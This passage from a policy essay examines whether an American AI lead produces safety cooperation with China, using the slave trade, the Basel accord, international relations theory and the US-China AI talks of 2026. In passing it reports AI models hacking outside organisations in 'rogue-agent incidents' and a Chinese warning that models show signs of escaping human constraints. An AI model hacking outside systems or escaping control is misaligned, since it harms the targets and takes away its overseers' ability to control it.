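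Britain also undercut its own campaign against the slave trade. Until 1846 it taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its colonies, which by then used free labour. This cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, so Parliament made the duties equal. In doing so, Britain gave up one of its best peaceful means of pressure, access to its own market. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 a year from West Africa.

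### Access to New York and London

Market access was the main source of pressure behind the Basel accord of 1988, an agreement on bank capital. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The accord required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A loan to an ordinary company counted in full, a home mortgage counted half, and a loan to a rich country's government did not count. A bank with $100 million in company loans and $100 million in mortgages therefore needed $12 million of capital.

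After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told American regulators to make banks hold more capital. The banks complained that Japanese competitors, which held less and could lend more cheaply, would take their customers. AI companies make much the same argument about Chinese developers today.

In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common capital standard of their own, and foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan's banks depended on access to both cities, and Japan joined within months. It won one large concession, which let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on the shares they held as capital. The other leading financial countries followed, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard, although most had no part in writing it.

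The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the Basel Accord moved wealth from Japanese banks to American ones. In their account, American politicians wanted safer banks without a loss of business, so they pushed part of the cost onto Japan. If they are right, the accord fits the coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory, although the United States was losing its lead in banking. Most of the world's largest banks were Japanese, but their size mattered less than their need for access to financial markets that Washington and London controlled.

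The threat was also conditional, since a bank that raised enough capital could stay in New York. An export control that denies China chips regardless of what it does about safety gives Beijing no such reason to comply.

The Basel banking accord is still a poor guide to a contest between great powers. Japan competed with the United States in banking but relied on it for defence. Even so, when Japanese share prices collapsed in the 1990s, the Japanese government let weak banks overstate their capital. China is freer to refuse American rules, and it would have far more to gain from hiding a powerful AI system than Japan had from hiding bad loans.

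### Whether order needs a dominant state

Scholars have debated since the 1980s how much an international order depends on its leader. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that governments can keep cooperating without a hegemon if they deal with one another repeatedly and can see who is cheating. International institutions help by supplying that information, and keeping an old institution is easier than building a new one. If his argument holds for AI, safety rules could survive China's catching up, provided inspections and regular reporting were already in place. An American lead would help set up the system but would matter less afterwards.

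Snidal argued that a small group of states could together fill the hegemon's role. Suppose preventing a worldwide AI accident is worth 10 in total and costs 6, with America getting 45 percent of the benefit and China 35 percent. Neither would pay alone, because their gains are only 4.5 and 3.5. Together they gain 8, so they can split the cost and both come out ahead. If either stopped paying, the other would stop too, so neither can free-ride. Snidal's argument implies that joint AI rules are possible when the two countries are near parity, but only if both governments recognise the danger and can check on each other.

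John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), put more weight on how a leading state behaves while it is still strong. He argued that a wise leader binds itself with institutions that limit its power, which gives weaker states a reason to join and makes the order last after the leader declines. Democracies do this more convincingly because outsiders can watch their debates and try to influence them. On this view, American AI rules would last if they also restrained America and gave other countries a say, but a voluntary pact that a president could drop would not reassure them for long.

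Dominic Tierney reverses the usual argument: he thinks competition drives great powers to build order, because a state without a serious challenger has little need to make the effort. He would expect serious AI rules when China is close behind or when a crisis has frightened both countries, and complacency when America is far ahead. American officials did show such complacency about the bomb in 1946. But Tierney's theory does not explain the suppression of the slave trade, where Britain took on the largest burden without needing help against a challenger.

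William Wohlforth argued in a 1999 article that America's advantage after the Cold War was so large, and covered so many kinds of power, that no other state could sensibly challenge it. He thought this removed the rivalry for leadership that had caused earlier great wars. His argument implies that AI rules would hold as long as America was far ahead in everything that mattered, including its economy and armed forces. A lead in AI models alone would not be enough. However, Wohlforth was mainly explaining peace, and a rival deterred from war could still refuse to admit inspectors.

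The nuclear record on rules between rivals fits Snidal's and Tierney's arguments better than Wohlforth's. The United States got no agreements from the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but got several when the two were near parity. Parity alone was not enough, though, since both governments had by then lived through the Cuban missile crisis and knew that a war could destroy them. Wohlforth's and Ikenberry's arguments apply better to an order among allies, where a leader can offer protection and a share in decisions.

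### Who would follow

A country can have the best technology without having any followers. In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025) define a technological leader as a state that sets rules and standards other states accept. By this definition, states that only buy or copy its products are not followers. Fang and Zhang contrast Usain Bolt, the world's fastest sprinter, whose competitors did not regard him as their leader, with Sebastian Coe, a champion runner who later headed the sport's governing body and changed its rules.

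Fang and Zhang compare American and Chinese AI policy documents from 2016 to 2025. By their account, America has mainly attracted democratic allies, through shared research, open software and principles such as those of the OECD, which more than fifty countries have adopted. China has attracted developing countries with data centres, networks and affordable finance, and it builds its own standards into the systems. Its programme of digital infrastructure abroad, the Digital Silk Road, has more than 130 projects. Fang and Zhang expect the outcome of the rivalry to depend mostly on which country can win and keep followers.

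Followers also weigh security and politics against price. After an American campaign against the Chinese company Huawei, Britain, Australia and Canada restricted or banned its equipment, even though it was good and cheap. Other governments hedge by working with both sides. Endorsing the OECD principles is a weaker sign of support than banning Huawei, because a government can endorse transparency without spending anything, while replacing a telephone network is expensive.

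This distinction weakens Anthropic's expectation that selling American AI will enlarge the coalition that sets the norms. A government might use Claude in its ministries and still reject American safety rules, just as a government that downloads a Chinese model has not accepted China's rules. Fang and Zhang also describe how leading states must choose between keeping their technology to themselves, which protects their advantage, and opening it to others, which wins influence. The United States would have to share valuable technology to win followers, and some of it would probably reach China.

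Kindleberger feared that a capable country would not lead. In 2017 the political scientist Joseph Nye called this the Kindleberger Trap and worried that China might fall into it. America could do so with AI. In the slave trade and in banking, the leading country imposed rules on its own companies before it pressed other countries to adopt them. The United States has only a voluntary accord with its AI companies, so its allies have little to copy. The European Union has binding rules, but Fang and Zhang find that few countries outside it truly follow them.

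If America and its allies adopted common safety tests, they could require them for any AI sold in their markets. Chinese companies that wanted those customers would have a reason to comply, as Japanese banks did. But the tests would not cover models that China kept for its armed forces or for AI research, which are the systems America would most want to inspect.

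## What the American lead bought in talks with China, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when America is far ahead. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026, while America led by a few months in models and by much more in chips. By early December they had announced a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and plans to keep talking, and American officials also reported a promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The two governments had announced no inspections and no limits on what either country may build.

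### What the two governments agreed in Beijing

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 trade became the main issue between the two countries. America raised tariffs, and China replied with export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

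President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The evidence suggests that the visit produced less than the AI safety protocol some accounts credit it with. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an agreement to launch a new round of talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm goods and rare earths, and does not mention AI. In September both governments announced that they would set up an AI dialogue, which makes it unlikely that a protocol had been in force since May.

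The two governments also described the wider result differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, finds that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. Such ambiguity helps a summit succeed, but it is a poor basis for safety rules, which both sides need to understand in the same way.

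### September and November

Before the next round of talks, each side said what it wanted, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) collects their statements. In late August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, previewed an agenda that included keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. On 8 September he ruled out a pause in development "because the Chinese won't pause".

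China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions that many observers took to be Beijing's: the talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and America should first prove that its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, to continue in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the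 new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

The two governments have not fully agreed on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's official news agency still calls it artificial intelligence.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump told NBC that he and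 Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent made the most definite claim the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that neither country will launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so it is unclear whether Beijing thinks it promised as much as Bessent reported.

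### Strength, fear or trade

American officials have said that China is willing to talk because the United States is in a position of strength. Other observers point to a shared fear of losing control of AI, or to bargaining over trade and chips. These explanations overlap but lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
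| American strength | China gives more than it gets, and gives more as the lead grows | China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after new chip restrictions | The known terms are reciprocal, and resemble those of 2024 |
| Shared fear of AI | Talks focus on accidents and misuse, and advance after incidents | The incident channel; plans to compare testing methods | Washington ruled out a pause; the agreement to talk came before July's rogue-agent incidents |
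| Trade bargaining | Trade officials run the talks, and AI terms move with tariffs and chips | The September dialogue took place inside trade talks | Tighter chip rules did not stop the AI talks |

It is hard to find anything that Beijing gave up because of the American lead. Xi told Trump in November that AI should remain under human control, but he had already said much the same in July, at the launch of a new Chinese-led AI organisation. The timing doesn't support the American explanation either, because most estimates of the lead in models had shrunk over the preceding year.

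Chips gave Washington less leverage than it might have expected. The administration allows Nvidia to sell China its H200, a chip one tier below the best, under license. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was many years behind. Chinese laboratories may want American chips badly, but their government seems willing to accept a shortage to become independent, so an offer of H200s is worth less to Chinese negotiators than to the companies that would use them.

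Fear of accidents explains the content of the agreement better. An alert channel is useful to both governments if they expect accidents, and it gives neither an advantage over the other. They agreed on the channel in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their own models had hacked outside organisations. Those incidents came too late to explain the May agreement, though Anthropic had revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos a month before it.

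The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that usually sides with the Democrats, suggests why Beijing might care. Chinese leaders probably believe they have their own laboratories under control, and worry more that an American company will rush out a model it can't control. If so, China would be talking to Washington mainly because the American lead makes the United States the most likely source of an accident.

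But the shared fear did not lead to any restraint. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear war, fuel supplies, the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, but not AI.

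Trade shaped the form of the talks. The Treasury secretary led the American side, China's commerce ministry announced the first session, and each summit also dealt with tariffs and farm exports. Both sides also had exports they could withhold. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that America eased some chip controls while China suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. America's AI lead gives it less bargaining power over China because China can hold up materials that American factories need.

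But trade negotiators have no obvious reason to want a hotline for warnings about runaway AI. Most likely, the trade truce gave officials regular occasions to meet, and worry about accidents gave them something to agree on. American strength may have helped persuade China to negotiate, but it had little visible effect on the terms.

Washington may have gained knowledge of China that does not appear in any agreement. Former American officials told Chow that the talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about America in the same way. This knowledge could be worth more than the promises, because without it each government might misjudge how close the other is to a breakthrough.

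### How much Washington asked for

A country won't use its lead to seek rules it does not want. These modest results may therefore not be evidence against Anthropic's argument, because America may not have tried to get more.

Its conduct elsewhere suggests that it mostly did not. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 the United States declined to sign the joint declaration, and that July it announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency that had drawn up the most widely adopted ethical guidelines on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the meetings of mid-2026. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states discussed AI in one forum for the first time. The United States took part at working level, sending an adviser from the White House science office who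 spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

The G7 summit in France in June might have suited America better, since the other members are its allies. The leaders had lunch with AI executives and adopted a declaration on protecting children online. Their texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 scheme under which companies report how they manage AI risks.

Washington put much more effort into Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined at a summit in Washington in June, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Governments are following American leadership on these issues. Their cooperation resembles the part of Amodei's entente that shares technology and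 secures the chip supply, but it lacks the part that sets safety standards.

At home, an executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress says the administration has been running a secret licensing system. The administration used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

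The same system exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration considered acting against them, but American technology companies objected. So in the market Washington controls most, its restrictions fall harder on American developers than on Chinese ones. Regulators once used market access to press rules on Japanese banks, but nobody has used access to American customers to press safety rules on Chinese AI companies.

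Bessent did propose common rules for keeping dangerous models from non-state actors and for comparing tests. The first proposal resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Washington's approach was still light. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported that the Americans had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

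This is the unwilling leader Kindleberger worried about. The coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory fits the evidence slightly better, because America has used its power over chips energetically. But it has used that power to keep its lead, and there is no public sign that it offered to relax the chip rules in return for Chinese safety measures.

CCTV's second condition, that America regulate itself first, may have been meant to embarrass Washington. But Britain also regulated itself first over the slave trade, and Kokotajlo now recommends the same approach for AI. The voluntary White House Accord of late September was a small step towards meeting that condition.

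### China builds alternatives

China has responded by offering other countries an AI organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit, where the Americans skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with headquarters planned in Shanghai.

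China's offer suits many governments. Before the Geneva meeting the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that wants data centres, training and free models can get them from Shanghai without accepting any American rules, and China gains followers even though its models are weaker.

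In October China also began to copy the American method. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that on the 16th China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

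China seems not to have resigned itself to being behind, since the draft list protects Chinese technology that Beijing considers worth withholding. The list could also become a bargaining tool, as the rare earth controls did. Its generous exemptions suggest that China does not want to lose the foreign users of its open models.

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become much stronger. In *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The same month, China's economic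 planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

The Qiushi essay weakens the view that Chinese leaders see AI only as a general-purpose technology like electricity. That improves the prospects for an agreement but is less reassuring about preventive war, because leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion could also believe that a rival might win by starting one first.

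China appears to be hedging. It has agreed to reciprocal steps that require it to give up little, while developing its own chips, organisation and export controls. If it had accepted American leadership, it would have adopted American tests or let the United States define which models are dangerous. But it also stayed in the talks when Washington tightened the chip rules on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, which it probably would not have done if it were simply resisting. China would behave this way whether it expected to catch up or was unsure.

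### Why six months of talks prove little

In 2026 the American lead in models was much smaller than the one Anthropic has in mind, so the company could say that nobody has yet tested its claim. Other things also changed at the same time, including tariffs, chip rules, rare earth supplies and the models' behaviour, and one short run of meetings is too little evidence to separate their effects.

The outcome was also likely under all three explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Suppose an observer first considers the three equally likely and assumes, for simplicity, that only one is right. The observer puts the chance of an alert channel and a general promise at 60 percent if American strength is driving the talks, 80 percent if fear is, and 70 percent if trade is. After seeing that result, the observer should put the chances of the three explanations at about 29, 38 and 33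 percent, close to the original third each.

A major, one-sided Chinese concession, such as admitting American inspectors, would be much more informative, but China has made none. If the observer gave such a concession a 30 percent chance if American strength was responsible and a 5 percent chance under either of the other explanations, seeing one would raise the probability that strength was responsible to 75 percent.

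Better evidence of what drives cooperation may come soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still need to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The restrictions on renting advanced chips should also begin to hurt Chinese developers in 2027. If American strength drives cooperation, Beijing should then offer more on safety to get relief from the restrictions. If trade drives it, Beijing is more likely to retaliate with rare earths or its new list of AI technologies. If fear drives it, the next real step will probably follow the next serious accident, regardless of which country's model causes it.
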